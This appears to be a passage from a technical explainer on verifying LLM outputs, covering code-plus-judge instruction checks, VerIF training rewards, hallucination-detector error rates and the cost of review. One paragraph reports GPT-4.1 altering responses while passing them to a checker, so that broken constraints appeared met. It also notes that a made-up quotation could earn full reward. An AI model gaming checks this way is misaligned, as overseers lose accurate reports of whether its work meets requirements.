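The single judgement accepted 347 of the 429 responses that broke an instruction. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting, so a response with the right topic and tone but the wrong length often passed. Checking constraints separately helped, and using code added nearly 11 more points.

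Letting a model write and run the checks also created new errors. In 23 cases, GPT-4.1 changed the response while passing it to the checking program, and the changed text met constraints that the original had broken. Software could avoid this by giving the program the original text directly. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF's F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for a single judgement. The model often put constraints in the wrong group, and it wrote programs that tested for a topic such as education by searching for the word "education". For a constraint as common as a word limit, a checker that a person has written and tested is safer.

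### VerIF and hybrid rewards

The same division of work can produce rewards for training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, call constraints *hard* if simple rules can check them and *soft* if checking them requires an understanding of meaning. Their method, VerIF, checks length, format and keywords with code, and everything else with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each of the two checks gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints of its type and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so a response that meets only the hard constraints earns 0.5.

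The first test of the idea used pairs of responses, and the checker had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. This benchmark is called IFBench but is unrelated to Ai2's benchmark of the same name. The worse response broke only hard constraints in some pairs and only soft constraints in others.

| Correct choices | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
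| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Scores far below 50% on a choice between two responses suggest that ties counted as failures. The combination roughly matched the better method on each kind of constraint, but chose correctly in only 58.1% of pairs.

Peng and colleagues then trained Tülu 3 SFT, an open model already tuned on example answers, with the full method and with parts of it removed. They tested the resulting models on IFEval, on the last turn of the multi-turn benchmark Multi-IF, and on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints.

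| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, model for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Model for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Model for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Checking hard constraints with code scored two to three points higher than having the model check everything. Leaving out the soft constraints lowered scores much more, and on CFBench the trained model did worse than the untrained one. About 77.7% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so a reward based only on code ignored most of the constraints. The full method scored highest except on CFBench, where checking only soft constraints scored one point higher.

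The choice of judge also mattered. When the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger than QwQ-32B but doesn't reason before it answers, the trained model scored 76.9 on IFEval. But QwQ-32B was slow, taking about 180 seconds on eight GPUs to score each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took about 120 seconds on one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

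Training with VerIF avoided the large drop in general answer quality that other researchers found after training on code checks alone. Tülu 3 SFT's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while a reasoning model's score fell slightly from 16.6 to 15.5. But VerIF's judge checks whether a response follows the instructions, not whether it is true. A made-up quotation in the requested style would still get the full reward, so a developer who wants accurate summaries has to add a separate comparison with the article.

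### Checking the 940 summaries that pass

In the earlier example, 940 of the 1,000 summaries passed the length check, and 80 of those 940 contained an unsupported claim. The error rates of gpt-6-sol and pplx on context inconsistency show roughly what a second check could add.

| Of 940 summaries within the limit | gpt-6-sol's rates | pplx's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught, out of 80 | 75 | 55 |
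| False alarms, out of 860 clean summaries | 248 | 28 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 66% |
| Accepted summaries with an unsupported claim | 0.8% | 2.9% |

Either check would find far more unsupported claims than the 10 the word counter caught. But at gpt-6-sol's rates, more than three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, because clean summaries greatly outnumber faulty ones.

These illustrative rates come from RAGTruth, a dataset of older models' responses that include summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. On the summaries alone, balanced accuracy was 72% for pplx and 82% for gpt-6-sol, so pplx would probably do worse here than the table suggests.

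Some of the false alarms may also be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a relabelled version of the dataset that identifies errors in 676 responses the original annotators had marked as clean. In one, the source reported that 100 people were ill (95 passengers and five crew), but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew".

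Human labels are generally a weak standard for this task. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), single annotators were about 77% accurate even after two rounds of training, and labels that two annotators agreed on were 89% accurate. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked labels on two older sets of summaries. When two LLM judges agreed on a label that differed from the original, human adjudicators sided with the judges in 55 of 63 cases on one set and 15 of 21 on the other. However, the adjudicators had read the judges' reasons, which may have influenced them.

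### Order and cost

Running the word counter first saves little money in this example, because only 60 of the 1,000 summaries fail the word count and can skip the content check. The order matters more if the system repairs its outputs. A model that shortens a 140-word summary may introduce a new error, so the content check has to run on the shortened version. If the model then rewrites a sentence to correct a false claim, the word counter has to run again.

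Checking 940 summaries would cost about $3.90 with gpt-6-sol and $0.03 with pplx, at the average cost per context inconsistency item in Liu, Xue and colleagues' test. Human review would cost far more. If a person needs two minutes to compare a flagged summary with its article, reviewing the 323 flags expected at gpt-6-sol's rates would take nearly 11 hours, while the 83 expected at pplx's rates would take less than three. The extra eight hours would find about 20 more unsupported claims, which could be worthwhile for medical summaries but probably not for a list of news headlines.

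Cheap models can also work in sequence. Liu, Xue and colleagues had pplx judge every item for context inconsistency, then passed the 20% it was least confident about to another decision model, jev. Balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%, at just over 1% of gpt-6-sol's cost. However, they had chosen the share to pass on using the same items they scored. When they chose it on separate items, accuracy was 84.2%, and the lead over gpt-6-sol was no longer statistically significant.

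The sequence barely helped with instruction inconsistency, where its best result was 71.8%, seven points below gpt-6-sol. For a request like the running example, a cheap system would therefore use code to check the word limit and the JSON, a language identifier to check the French, and decision models to compare the claims with the article. It could use a larger model only for instructions about tone or content that code can't check.
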